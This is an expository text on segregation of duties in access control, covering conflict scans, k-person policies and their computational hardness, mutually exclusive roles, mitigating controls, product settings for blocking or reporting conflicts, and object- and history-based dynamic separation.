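Joining the accounts and expanding the roles gives each person's effective permissions, and testing the six rules gives the last column:

| Person | Create supplier | Raise order | Approve order | Receive goods | Enter invoice | Release payment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | | | | | Yes | Conflict: create supplier, release payment |
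| Ben | | | | | Yes | | None |
| Chloe | | Yes | Yes | | | | Conflict: raise order, approve order |
| Dev | | | | Yes | Yes | | Conflict: receive goods, enter invoice |
| Ella | | Yes | | | | Yes | None |

The scan checks five people against six rules, for 30 tests in total, and finds three conflicts, each with a different cause. Ana's conflict spans both systems, so a scan of either one alone would miss it. Chloe has only one role, purchasing manager, and her conflict appears only when the scan includes the role nested inside it. Anyone else who becomes a purchasing manager will have the same conflict. Dev kept a role that he no longer needs. Ella also has two permissions, but the matrix rates that pair as low-risk.

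Bogliolo (2026), in *Euclid-MCP*, wrote a scan like this as a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. His program stores facts about who has which role and which roles inherit from others. Its two rules are that nobody should both deploy code and approve its deployment, and that nobody should both create roles and assign them. It found 2 violators among 30 invented users, and 11 among 200 in a larger version. For any result, it can print the information needed in the fourth step as a proof tree, the chain of facts that leads from the person through a role to the permission.

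The same program can hypothetically add a role to a user and rerun a query, so an administrator could look for a conflict before granting the role. The Interior Business Center (IBC), a service centre in the US Interior Department, checks each request for new access against its segregation-of-duties matrix. It also reviews all users' access every quarter, which can catch people whose jobs have changed since the original request.

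### Policies that require three or more people

Testing people one at a time does not show what two of them could do together. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2004, study how to enforce the general kind of rule from the previous section, under which no *k* − 1 people may hold all *n* permissions between them (1 < *k* ≤ *n*). In symbols, for every choice of people *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ₋₁,

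{*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} ⊄ *P(u*₁*)* ∪ … ∪ *P(u*ₖ₋₁*)*

If a task must require at least *k* people, the ordinary check for a toxic combination is the case *k* = 2, which looks for any one person who has all the permissions needed to complete the task. With *k* = 3, two employees who collude still cannot complete it.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, which has four steps: order the goods, check the invoice, check the delivery and authorise payment. They require at least three people for the whole task, and different people for ordering and paying. In their invented company, one employee works in both the warehouse and finance, so she can check deliveries and authorise payments. Another works in both accounting and quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, so checking each employee for that pair of permissions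 finds no violation. Together, however, they can perform all four steps, which violates the three-person requirement.

No two of the five employees in the table above hold all six permissions between them, so the group satisfies a policy with *k* = 3. The group fails one with *k* = 4, because Ana, Chloe and Dev together hold all six. It also satisfies the policy for all six permissions with *k* = 2, although three of its members hold high-risk pairs of permissions.

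### Why the general check is hard

The simplest way to check the policy is to test every group of *k* − 1 people. The number of groups grows quickly:

| *k* | Groups to test among 1,000 people | Time at a million tests per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 individuals | A thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 499,500 pairs | Half a second |
| 4 | 166,167,000 triples | Under three minutes |
| 5 | 41,417,124,750 groups of four | Eleven and a half hours |
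| 11 | About 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten | Over eight billion years |

Li and colleagues prove that checking the policy directly is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that if a policy is broken, a list of *k* − 1 people is always enough to show it, because anyone can add up their permissions and confirm the violation. No comparable list shows that a policy holds, and no method can settle every large case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

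The proof uses set covering, a well-known hard problem. Given a list of items, a collection of sets that each contain some of those items, and a budget *B*, the problem is to decide whether *B* of the sets together contain every item. To turn this into a policy check, treat each item as a permission and each set as a person holding those permissions, and let *k* = *B* + 1. The policy fails exactly when *B* people cover the whole list. A program that could check every policy quickly could therefore solve every set-covering problem quickly.

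This matters little when *k* is small and fixed. The number of groups grows roughly as the number of people to the power *k* − 1, so the work becomes impractical mainly when *k* is large. For *k* = 2, the scan needs only one pass through the staff. A firm with three-person policies could still check them every night.

A firm can also shorten the search by grouping people who hold the same relevant permissions. Four permissions allow only 15 non-empty combinations, so even 1,000 employees reduce to at most 15 types. A second person of the same type adds no permissions to a group, so the program needs to test at most 105 pairs or 455 triples. If the policy held before somebody received a new role, the program can also limit the next check to groups that include that person, which for *k* = 3 means 999 pairs instead of 499,500.

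Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant (2016) study nearly the same calculation for the opposite purpose. *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* examines whether small teams can still do a task after some people become unavailable. If nobody is absent and one team is enough, this amounts to checking whether *t* people can cover all the permissions. A manager worried about staff illness wants that to be possible, but a segregation policy with *k* = *t* + 1 forbids it. Crampton and colleagues observe that the numbers in such problems appear to be small in practice, and they analyse which of them make the problem hard. An organisation may want both protections, but *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) notes, in its account of earlier work, that deciding whether it can have both is computationally hard.

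### Mutually exclusive roles

Many systems enforce segregation through roles instead of testing permissions directly. An administrator declares two roles mutually exclusive, and the software prevents one person from holding both. More generally, an administrator can list *m* roles and forbid anyone from holding *t* or more of them.

These exclusions are quick to check, however large the organisation is. The software counts how many of the named roles each person has and compares that number with *t*. When someone receives a new role, the software has to check only that person.

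In Li and colleagues' company, employees in engineering and quality control can place orders, the warehouse checks deliveries, accounting checks invoices, and finance authorises payments. The authors propose three exclusions:

- nobody may belong to more than one of warehouse, accounting and finance;
- nobody may belong to both engineering and finance;
- nobody may belong to both quality control and finance.

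The first of these rules requires three different people to check the delivery, check the invoice and pay, so the whole task needs at least three people. The other rules stop anyone who can order from also paying. Together, the rules enforce both policies even when people join the company or change departments.

That guarantee depends on which permissions each role contains. Kuhn's *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997) gives an example of how it can fail. Roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q contains permissions *b* and *c*. Role R also contains *b*, and role S contains *c*. Someone with P, R and S has all the permissions that the exclusion was meant to keep apart, without violating the rule.

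A later change to a role can create the same problem. Suppose a firm makes Buyer and Payer exclusive when only Payer can release payments. A year later, an administrator creates a Holiday cover role that can also release payments, and gives it to a buyer. The buyer can now order and pay, but the software reports no violation because the firm never made Buyer and Holiday cover exclusive. Purdue University's *Constraints in Role Based Access Control*, a set of lecture slides, warns that exclusions may stop enforcing the intended policy once role permissions change. According to the slides, people confuse the policy with the exclusions meant to enforce it partly because many authors call the exclusion itself "static separation of duty".

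Kuhn shows that exclusions are sufficient for *k* = 2 if the task's permissions are split between mutually exclusive roles and no permission in those roles appears in any other role. The Holiday cover role breaks this condition. A firm can easily check for duplicated permissions, but it may find the condition too strict if many of its roles overlap.

Without that condition, somebody has to verify that the exclusions enforce the policy for every possible assignment of people to roles. Li and colleagues prove that this verification is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where *k* = 2 and exclusions apply only between pairs of roles. It is hard because several roles may supply the same permission. To find a loophole, a program must choose at least one role for each permission without choosing two that exclude each other, and each choice restricts the rest.

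The researchers find this result surprising, but they do not conclude that exclusions are useless. The search for a loophole can be written as a satisfiability problem, a standard logic problem that existing programs solve efficiently in most cases. The size of the problem depends on the number of roles, not the number of people, and a European bank they cite had about 40,000 users but only 1,300 roles. The bank would also have to repeat the verification only when the contents of its roles changed, which happens less often than people changing roles.

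For an ordinary toxic combination, however, a firm has little reason to rely on exclusions alone. Testing people's actual permissions is easy when *k* = 2, and Li and colleagues favour this direct test over verifying exclusions when *k* is small. The test also finds the buyer with the Holiday cover role. A firm can use exclusions to block bad requests and the test to find conflicts the exclusions miss.

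### Generating suitable exclusions

An administrator could make every role exclude every other role. This enforces any policy that exclusions can enforce, but it may make some roles unusable. If a manager's role includes two roles that exclude each other, nobody can hold it. In *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, Chen and Li (2006) therefore look for exclusions that enforce the policy, leave every role usable, and restrict people no more than necessary.

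One algorithm begins with the strictest exclusions that leave every role usable, then weakens or removes them until any further change would let someone break the policy. The other begins with the administrator's existing exclusions and looks for an assignment of roles that satisfies them but violates the policy. It adds an exclusion that rules out this counterexample and repeats the search until no counterexample remains. The administrator can choose among the additions at each stage or have the program list every solution.

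Even a small problem can have many solutions. Chen and Li's program finds eight for a task that requires at least three people and has four roles with one permission each. If the four permissions are ordering, receiving, invoicing and paying, one solution makes the last three mutually exclusive but lets anyone who holds one of them also place orders. Another bars whoever pays from the other three duties and prevents anyone else from doing all three. The choice between them depends on how the office divides its work.

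Exclusions cannot always match a policy exactly. Li and colleagues prove that if a task needs *n* roles and a policy requires at least *k* people, with *k* greater than 2 but less than *n*, any set of exclusions strict enough to enforce the policy also forbids some assignments that the policy allows. For example, a policy might require at least three people to cover ordering, receiving goods, entering invoices and paying. One person could order and enter invoices, another could receive goods and a third could pay. A firm that has made ordering, invoicing and paying mutually exclusive would have to refuse this arrangement.

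If a single role contains every permission needed for a task, anyone with that role can complete the task alone, and no rule against combining roles can prevent it. The firm has to split the role before such rules can work.

### Bob and the limits of a snapshot

Every scan describes permissions at one moment, and so do most methods for verifying a policy. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, observes that existing tools need a complete policy and that users must rerun them whenever it changes. He develops a way to prove properties that still hold when rules are added later. For example, conference organisers could prove, before choosing a chair, that whoever they choose will be unable to review a paper he or she co-wrote. But the method assumes that nobody withdraws a rule, and organisations routinely take permissions away.

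Li and colleagues show how taking a permission away can hide a violation. Bob, who has permission to order goods, places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with one to authorise payments, and Bob authorises the payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once, so a scan of users' permissions would miss the violation even if it ran every second.

Their remedy is to deal with unfinished work when someone loses a permission. The firm can remove Bob's open orders from the system before changing his access, or keep a history of who performed each step on them. A later section describes checks that use this history to stop Bob when he tries to pay.

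A firm that cannot do either could still adapt its scan. If it normally pays for orders within 90 days, it can test every permission each person has held in the past 90 days, not just their current ones. This would flag Bob, along with many honest people who have changed jobs. An auditor would then need to check whether any of them had paid for an order they placed, but would have far fewer people to check than the whole staff.

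### One person with two accounts

The scan also fails if it treats one person as two. Suppose the bank's export identifies Ana only as "user 07", and nobody connects that account to her. The scan then counts one person who can create suppliers and another who can release payments, so it reports no conflict. The same mistake weakens a three-person policy, because three accounts that together hold all the permissions may belong to only two people.

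Administrators are often deliberately given two accounts, one for maintaining a system and another for everyday work. The Oklahoma A&M Board of Regents forbids employees with administrative access to its financial systems from using those accounts for operational or financial tasks. The rule is sensible, but an employee who ignores it can still use the permissions of both accounts, so the scan should check those permissions together.

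Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. If three people know the password to one payment account, all three can release payments, even if the system lists only one of them as its owner. The scan should add the account's permissions to each person's set. Accounts that match nobody should also be investigated. Some belong to former employees and some to software, which a later section covers. Until these accounts are identified, a scan that finds no conflicts rules them out only among the accounts it could match.

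### Administrators who can grant themselves the missing half

Suppose Ben, who had no conflicts in the worked example, becomes an administrator of the accounting system and can assign any role in it, including to himself. He still uses only the invoice screen, and a scan of his current permissions finds no conflicts. But he can give himself all five permissions in that system at any time. If the scan includes those, Ben breaks four of the six rules. The other two involve releasing payments, which he cannot do because it happens on the bank's website.

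His new power also means that the group no longer satisfies the policy with *k* = 3. Before the change, no two employees held all six permissions between them. Now Ben and Ana can obtain all six, and so can Ben and Ella, because both women can release payments.

Bogliolo's rule against letting one person both create and assign roles addresses part of this danger. Someone with both permissions can create a role containing any permissions she wants and assign it to herself. But if a suitable role already exists, permission to assign roles is enough. Software that blocks people from changing their own access helps, but an administrator may be able to assign the role to a second account she holds.

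*Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, from the accounting and consulting firm BDO, warns that the ability to change approval paths can weaken controls as much as a traditional conflict does. An employee who can remove the approval step from her own purchase order does not need permission to approve it. The Department of War's guide lists as high-risk both toxic combinations and access that can change identity, access, audit, security or workflow controls.

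A scan that reads only roles can easily miss all-powerful accounts. Kuhn proves that once any two roles exclude each other, no role can include all the others, because anyone who held it would break the exclusion. A system that enforces exclusions therefore cannot have an ordinary "root" role with every permission. If it has an all-powerful account, that account must work outside the role rules, so the scan needs to collect it separately.

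The report should list each administrator once, with the permissions he or she could obtain. Otherwise Ben would appear in four findings with the same cause, and findings about administrators could fill most of a large firm's report.

Even that report shows only what administrators could do. To find out whether an administrator has used this power, the firm needs the record of access changes. Ben could give himself the supplier role at two o'clock, create a false supplier, and remove the role at three, and a nightly scan would find nothing. An auditor should look for grants that people made to their own accounts and grants that lasted only a few hours. The firm should keep the record where Ben cannot edit it.

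## Clearing the conflicts that a scan finds

A first scan usually finds more conflicts than anyone can investigate one at a time. The City of College Station's *Audit of Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024) describes one such scan of the software the Texas city uses for accounting, payroll and purchasing. Of 470 active accounts, 128 had conflicts, with an average of 6.2 each, or roughly 800 hits, counting one for each rule a person breaks. All 49 rules the auditors tested had at least one violator.

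About 70% of the hits came from 17 of the city's 258 roles, because each of those roles contained both halves of a conflict. More than four-fifths of the hits involved 38 employees in finance and IT. Starting with the causes of the most hits is quicker than working down a list of names.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm tests its staff against the six high-risk pairs from the buying and paying matrix and gets 400 hits.

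| Step | Hits cleared | Hits left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First scan | | 400 |
| Correct a rule that raises false alarms | 60 | 340 |
| Rebuild three roles | 228 | 112 |
| Remove permissions that nobody needs | 70 | 42 |
| Reassign duties | 24 | 18 |
| Accept the rest with mitigating controls | 0 | 18 |

The firm clears false alarms first, so that nobody spends time removing harmless access. Sixty hits come from a screen that displays supplier records but cannot change them. The firm confirms this with a test account, then stops counting the screen as a way to maintain suppliers.

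Three roles cause 240 of the remaining 340 hits. The 120 site managers can raise and approve orders, and the 50 storekeepers can receive goods and enter invoices. The 14 people in finance support can do everything except approve orders, so each breaks five of the six rules. The firm takes order approval away from site managers and invoice entry away from storekeepers. It splits the finance support role into three and gives each person in it one part.

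This clears 228 hits instead of 240, because 12 site managers have a second role that also lets them approve orders. College Station's auditors describe a similar case in which a user could print cheques through two roles.

Next, the firm asks managers which permissions their staff still need. Seventy hits, including those of the 12 site managers, come from permissions left over from old jobs, finished projects and holiday cover. In the remaining 42, people use both permissions in their work. Managers reassign a duty in 24 of these and accept the other 18 with a mitigating control. Those 18 stay in the final count because the control leaves the conflict in place.

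This order saves work, but a few hits are too dangerous to leave for later. If someone can both change a supplier's bank account and release payments, a colleague should start checking those payments the same day.

### Fixing roles before people

Mastering SAP, a trade publication, also recommends starting with single roles. It suggests analysing them in the development system, where administrators build roles and can still correct them.

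The City of Tulsa's *Review of Roles Based Access in ERP* reports that, before the city's new financial system went live in December 2017, auditors found 35 roles that each contained a possible conflict. Twelve of these had no active users, so a scan of people alone would have missed them until someone was assigned one. The auditors' script tested each role by itself and then each person's combination of roles. The second test found conflicts involving another 27 roles that were harmless on their own.

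### What each remedy costs

When someone doesn't need a permission, removing it is the easiest remedy. In College Station, a compensation analyst in human resources had the budget manager's role, which let her manage accounts and post journal entries. The budget office thought she had received it to help with questions about staffing projections. It recommended immediately removing the role from her and creating a new one that would only let her view those projections.

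The main danger of removing a permission is blocking a task that somebody does only once a year. College Station's budget office sorted its changes into those to make immediately, those to test and those to discuss, and planned to avoid its busiest season. Sometimes the software makes removal impractical. In a test system, auditors used the city payroll staff's "superuser" permission to create a fictitious employee and process pay for him. But the staff could not do their work without that permission, because the vendor had made some ordinary payroll functions available only through it.

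Splitting a role takes more planning because it affects everyone who has the role, but it also keeps people who join later from getting the conflict. This matters in College Station, where IT staff copy a new employee's roles, along with any conflicts, from a predecessor or someone in a similar job. Splitting leaves the firm with more roles to maintain, and it doesn't help if an administrator gives both parts to the same person.

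Reassigning a duty is suitable when one person actually does both jobs. It removes the opportunity for fraud without stopping the work, but a colleague needs time and training to take over, and each handover can cause delay. The permissions have to move with the duty. College Station, for example, hired more accounting staff and took supplier payments away from one group of employees, but the group kept its access to the payment functions.

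Accepting the conflict with a mitigating control means that somebody has to carry out a review for as long as the conflict lasts. This option is easy to overuse because it changes nobody's job. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* calls such controls a "last resort", partly because they typically work only after a transaction is complete.

### What makes a mitigating control real

"Management reviews payments" is too vague to count as a mitigating control because it leaves out who reviews them, what that person looks at, and how anyone would know if the reviews stopped.

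Suppose the firm decides that Ana, from the earlier example, must keep her permissions to maintain suppliers and release payments. The firm could control the risk by having the head of sales review all new changes to suppliers' bank accounts every Monday, before the weekly payment run. He would confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number from the original contract, then sign and date the list of changes.

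The reviewer must be a named person who does not have the same conflict and does not report to Ana, because a subordinate may be reluctant to challenge her. The head of sales also has to know what fraud would look like, as the Office of the Washington State Auditor points out.

The record must be complete, and Ana must not be able to alter it. If she exports the list to a spreadsheet and emails it to him, she can delete a line first. The list should show every change, not just the current bank details, or it will miss an account that she altered and then restored. PCAOB's *Staff Views* (2009), guidance from the US regulator of company auditors, describes a small company whose managers rely on reports built into purchased software, which nobody at the company can alter. A reviewer can still misread a log that nobody has altered. College Station reuses former employees' user names after 12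 weeks, so an old entry may appear to belong to the wrong person.

The frequency of reviews should depend on how much harm someone with conflicting permissions could do between them. A monthly review of weekly payments could allow four false payments before anyone looks. Under the GAO standards, a control is more precise when staff perform it consistently and promptly, on detailed data instead of totals. Where managers would prefer to prevent a problem but cannot, the standards call for stronger and faster detection.

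Finally, the review has to leave evidence that someone did the checking. A signature on every list is weak evidence, because a busy manager can sign without reading. Notes of which suppliers he called and how he handled any discrepancies are better. In another PCAOB example, a storeroom keeper at an office furniture company can also change the stock records. The purchasing manager makes spot-checks and compares the stock with the general ledger, which the keeper cannot edit. The auditor inspects the paperwork for some of these checks and finds out whether the company resolved any discrepancies.

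College Station shows how much can depend on such a review. Its software lets people approve their own entries, a risk that management says it recognised when the software was installed and addressed through policies and procedures. An earlier audit found more than 5,132 self-approved additions and changes to supplier records between 2015 and 2022. These were not necessarily fraudulent, and another manager was supposed to review them, but that review took place outside the software and depended entirely on people remembering to do it. The auditors found no self-approvals after 2022, although two employees could still make them. A later section considers how often after-the-fact reviews catch fraud.

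### Teams too small to divide the work

A two-person office cannot separate six duties among its own staff, but it can bring in people from outside. The Washington guide suggests that a small local government ask an elected official to review its records, or trade reviews with a neighbouring government. The government could also have the county auditor process its payments, hire a payroll service, or pay an outside accountant to reconcile the bank account. The PCAOB also accepts that a small company can use outsiders to separate duties without hiring full-time staff.

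Outsourcing helps only if it takes some power away from the employee. If a clerk can still add names to the list that the payroll service pays, she can invent an employee as easily as before. Someone else at the office should send new names to the service.

Customers can also act as a check on a cashier who can adjust their accounts. The Washington guide suggests that someone other than the cashier send customers a detailed statement and ask them to call management with questions. This costs little more than postage and doesn't require another accountant. It works less well for unexpected income, because there may be nobody outside the office who knows how much should have arrived.

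Compulsory holidays are another option, if a colleague does the absent person's work. This may expose a fraud that needs daily attention, such as using today's receipts to cover yesterday's theft. The guide from the Office of the Washington State Auditor therefore says that offices should not hold work until an employee returns, and recommends training staff in each other's jobs. Its 2026 edition also includes an appendix for accounting departments of one to three people.

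For a very small team, the most useful first step is often to give an outsider direct access to the bank statements. A bookkeeper can falsify the books, but it is much harder to falsify statements that the outsider gets directly from the bank.

### Exceptions that never expire

An exception is permission to keep a conflict for a stated reason, but it often remains after that reason no longer applies. In 2024, College Station's budget staff could override pending approvals because of a 2014 plan that no longer matched how the city worked. Tulsa set a clearer end point when it gave 88 people wide access for training, since it planned to remove that access when the new system went live.

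Products differ in how much they help manage the conflicts a company decides to allow. According to Micro Focus' *Understanding the Separation of Duties Policy Options*, a reviewer who allows a violation does so for a certain period and can specify mitigating controls. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, an administrator who overrides a conflict must enter a reason, but the instructions mention no end date, so a company using it may need to keep its own list of end dates.

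An exception should also end if its mitigating control does. If the head of sales leaves and nobody takes over his Monday review, Ana has the same conflict with nothing to mitigate it. The firm should record the reviewer's name with the exception, and reconsider the exception when that person changes jobs. Before renewing an exception, somebody should read the evidence from past reviews. If there is none, the firm has been running the risk without a control.

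Automatic removal at the end date is safest, but it can stop a payroll run if nobody notices the date approaching. A warning a few weeks earlier gives the manager time to reassign the duty or argue for an extension. Emergency access, covered in a later section, needs a much shorter limit.

### Blocking, approving or reporting

Clearing old conflicts achieves little if people can request new ones. Software can refuse a conflicting request, send it for extra approval, or allow it and report it afterwards. Okta's *Configure app request settings* and Micro Focus' *Creating and Assigning Separation of Duties Approval Policies* describe several settings, and business software from Microsoft and IFS has its own settings.

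| Product and setting | What happens when access would cause a conflict |
| --- | --- |
| Okta: block (default) | The user can see the access but cannot request it |
| Okta: allow with custom settings | The user sees a warning; a special approval sequence and time limit apply |
| Okta: allow | The user sees a warning; the usual approval applies |
| Micro Focus: auto deny | Nobody can request or approve the access |
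| Micro Focus: owner approval | The owner of the rule must approve the request |
| Micro Focus: no policy or default set | The request needs no approval from the rule's owner, who must deal with the conflict after detection |
| Microsoft: Dynamics 365 | An administrator must deny the role or allow it with a written reason |
| IFS | A report shows the conflict; the user's access does not change |

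In the IFS analysis, a red mark means that a conflict is "Not Allowed", but it doesn't stop the user from doing anything. A manager who sees the label could easily believe that the user is blocked.

Blocking is best for combinations that nobody should ever have. It is a poor choice for an untested rule, because a false alarm stops an employee from working, and the frustrated employee may borrow a colleague's password. A firm could run a new rule in reporting mode for a month, correct its errors and then start blocking.

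Extra approval suits conflicts that are sometimes justified, but its effectiveness depends on who approves. Micro Focus's product lets a firm require two approvals in separate steps, and prevents people from approving their own violations or approving at both steps. If the firm lists two approvers in one step, either can complete it alone. The product also skips approval if the person receiving access already has the same violation, unless the firm has banned that violation outright. An employee with an old exception for printing cheques might therefore gain permission to make urgent bank transfers without a new decision, if the same rule covers both.

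Even blocking misses some conflicts. Okta compares a request only with the access the person has when submitting it. If Ben requests the supplier role and the payment role on the same morning, neither request conflicts with his existing access, and he may receive both. Okta advises approvers to look at all of a person's open requests and to run regular reviews. Its conflict settings also do not cover requests for administrator roles. Dynamics 365 does not check people who receive roles through a Windows domain group.

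Some companies deliberately create a way around the block on incompatible access. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes how to stop someone who has one bundle of access from requesting an incompatible one. Microsoft suggests setting up additional bundles for cases that need to override this check. Anyone who receives access this way belongs on the list of exceptions, with an end date.

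### Measuring progress

The number of conflicts is the obvious measure, and the easiest to manipulate. A firm can reduce it by deleting a rule without changing anyone's access. An IFS administrator can change a conflict's severity from "Not Allowed" to "Warning", which turns the red marks yellow. SAP's reports can leave out conflicts that have a mitigating control, which would reduce the invented firm's count from 18 to zero. Mastering SAP advises including these conflicts during a first clean-up.

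Changing a rule is sometimes right, as it was for the 60 false alarms, but the firm should report that change separately. It can run the old and new rules on the same day's data, so that any difference in hits comes from the rules. In the example, 382 hits disappeared, 60 because the firm corrected a rule and 322 because it changed what people could do.

The count can also rise because the scan has improved. If the firm adds the bank's website to its scan, it will find conflicts like Ana's that existed all along. Each conflict adds one to the total, however serious it is, so removing a minor one from 60 people looks like more progress than removing one person's power to create fake employees and pay them.

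More useful measures include the number of people with high-risk conflicts, the age of the oldest unresolved one, and the number of exceptions past their end date. For mitigating controls, the firm can count the reviews that took place on time and left evidence. The number of new conflicts each month shows whether the firm has fixed the way people receive access or is only removing conflicts after they appear.

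The time it takes to remove access is also worth tracking, because someone who changes jobs may hold conflicting permissions until the old ones are removed. College Station took an average of 32 days to deactivate the accounts of people who left in 2023. IT staff could usually deactivate an account within one business day of hearing about a departure, but in a sample of 21 cases, departments took an average of 23 days to tell them. Notifying IT automatically could therefore save the city far more time than speeding up IT's work.

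## Checking for conflicts at the moment of the act

Suppose a small firm has two managers, Farah and George, who can each raise and approve payments. A scan reports a conflict for each of them. The firm could clear it by letting Farah only raise payments and George only approve them, but then no payment could go out while either was on holiday. The firm needs a narrower rule that lets both managers keep both permissions but stops either from approving a payment he or she raised.

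Static separation cannot express that rule, because it limits only which permissions a person may hold. Dynamic separation limits what a person may do in a session or to a given object, and the software checks that limit when she acts. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) also uses the example of raising and approving payments, and warns that a static ban may cost a business more than the losses it prevents. It notes that the dynamic rule requires software to check the user's identity as well as her role. Farah and George have the same roles, so roles alone cannot show which of them raised a payment.

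### Four kinds of dynamic separation

Simon and Zurko's *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997) collected the variations that earlier authors had proposed and added a new one. In the example, Farah raises payment 101 and George raises payment 102.

Simple dynamic separation lets Farah hold both the raising role and the approving role, but not use them at the same time. The software needs to record only which roles each person currently has active.

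Object-based separation lets Farah use both roles at once, but she may not act on the same payment twice, so the software must record everyone who has acted on each payment. She can approve payment 102 but not 101. She also cannot correct a typing error in 101, since that would be a second act.

Under operational separation, a person may hold several roles as long as those roles don't together cover every step of a business task. The software needs a list of the steps and the permissions in each role, but no record of past acts, so this is close to a static rule even though Simon and Zurko class it as dynamic. If a payment has only two steps, raising and approving, Farah cannot hold both roles. Adding a third step, releasing the money, would let her hold the first two and approve her own payment.

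History-based separation, the kind Simon and Zurko added, lets Farah hold every role but stops her from performing every step on the same payment or group of payments. The software must therefore record who did what to which payment. Simon and Zurko describe this record as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and objects, in which each cell shows whether a given person has performed a given action on a given object.

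| Kind | Can Farah approve 101, which she raised? | Can she approve 102, which George raised? | What the software must record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles | Roles active now |
| Object-based | No | Yes | Who has acted on each payment |
| Operational | No, she cannot hold both roles | No, for the same reason | Steps of the task and permissions in each role |
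| History-based | No | Yes | Who did what to which payment |

The table treats a payment as having two steps. With three, the literal history-based definition would let Farah raise and approve 101 if somebody else released the money. The firm can avoid this by treating raising and approving as a task of their own. Simon and Zurko's rule for purchase orders does so, and applied to payments it becomes:

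*u* may approve payment *o* only if some other person *v* ≠ *u* has raised *o*.

This rule also enforces the order of the steps, because nobody can approve a payment that doesn't exist yet. But if a purchase needs two approvals, either approver can go first, and the software must hold the purchase until both have approved.

### A person who logs in twice

Simple dynamic separation has a serious weakness. At nine o'clock Farah logs in, activates the raising role, raises payment 101 and logs out. At five past nine she logs in again, activates the approving role and approves 101. She has made a payment alone without breaking any rule, because she never had both roles active at once.

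Li and colleagues argue that banning two roles in one session does not enforce segregation of duties. Each session belongs to one user, so a task that requires two people always takes at least two sessions. A rule that applies within one session cannot control who acts in the others. Simon and Zurko acknowledge the same gap in their discussion of purchase orders.

The objection matters because many people mean this rule when they say "dynamic separation of duty". *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, by Li, Byun and Bertino, quotes the definition in the American standard approved in 2004, which limits the roles a user can activate "in one session". Under that wording, Farah could even keep two sessions open at the same time.

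A session limit does serve least privilege. If Farah opens an infected attachment while only her raising role is active, the malicious program can raise a false payment in her name but cannot approve George's. This protection is useful, but a firm that wants two people to handle each payment needs a rule that applies to the payment rather than the session.

Cleverly designed roles do not solve the problem either. *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* (Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr) shows that the standard model of users, roles and sessions cannot express object-based separation if it has fewer roles than permissions. The paper treats each operation on each object as a separate permission, so 1,000 invoices with three steps each would need at least 3,000 roles. Because the standard model describes only what a user could do in a session,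 the paper adds a record of the operations that people actually performed.

### Nash and Poland's two examples

The term "object-based" comes from Nash and Poland's 1990 paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*. One of its two commercial examples is an invented purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A static rule would confine each group to its own step, but Nash and Poland observe that real offices don't work that way. An officer with time to spare may help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and a supervisor never authorises payment of one she verified.

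The rule lets a user perform a step on an invoice if she has permission for that kind of step and has performed no other step on that invoice. To enforce this, each invoice has a label with one space for each kind of step. A space contains the name of whoever performed the step, or a marker meaning "not yet executed" or "not permitted". Before each step, the software checks that the user has the permission, that the invoice allows the step, and that her name is not in any other space. If a later change to the invoice invalidates the verification, the software can clear the verifier's name so that somebody has to verify the invoice again.

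Nash and Poland also consider what happens when colleagues are at lunch and the only supervisor in the office entered the invoice herself. She cannot authorise it, and staff may start borrowing passwords to get around the rule. Their solution is to let a colleague repeat the entry step without changing any data, which replaces her name with his on the label so that she can authorise the invoice. They compare this to crossing out a signature so that another person can sign and take over the responsibility. It protects the firm only if the colleague actually checks the invoice.

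Nash and Poland used the invoices to criticise proposals for enforcing Clark and Wilson's rules with the mechanisms in the Orange Book, the military's security criteria. One such proposal attached a fixed list of roles to each step. If the officer role were on the lists for both entering and verifying, one officer could do both to the same invoice. The invoice rule fits Clark and Wilson's model only if the list of permitted actions names individual users and data items, as they originally specified. Some later authors had simplified this to a list of job functions.

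The other example is a real product, the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It met neither the Orange Book criteria nor all of Clark and Wilson's rules. A clerk typed in the details, and two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, checked and approved them. The device then produced an eight-digit code to show the recipient that the instruction was genuine. Each morning the managers activated one or two officers from each team, which made it harder for a dishonest officer to predict who his partner would be.

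The RGL250 did not meet the Orange Book's requirements or Clark and Wilson's, because clerks did not log in. The Orange Book required a system to authenticate everyone who used it directly, even in class C1, one of its least demanding classes. Clark and Wilson required the same for anyone who ran one of their inspected programs. Yet several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors widely accepted them. Nash and Poland explain that the officers, who did log in, were responsible for checking the clerks' work.

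The device's design is defensible, though its wide use doesn't prove that it prevented fraud. If a Green officer typed a false instruction himself, the device would not detect this, but he would still need a Yellow officer to approve it. The device used fixed teams rather than object-based separation. The lesson for someone designing a dynamic check is to identify the steps that the protection depends on and make sure the system records who performed them.

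### Two ways of using history

The label on Nash and Poland's invoices resembles an idea from Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*. Sandhu attaches to each object an expression that lists the steps it must go through and who may perform each one. As people perform the steps, the expression turns into a history of the object. In the payment example, with a cashier named Hana who releases the money, it would develop like this:

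| Moment | Raise | Approve | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | A manager | A manager | A cashier |
| After Farah raises it | Farah | A manager | A cashier |
| After George approves it | Farah | George | A cashier |
| After Hana releases it | Farah | George | Hana |

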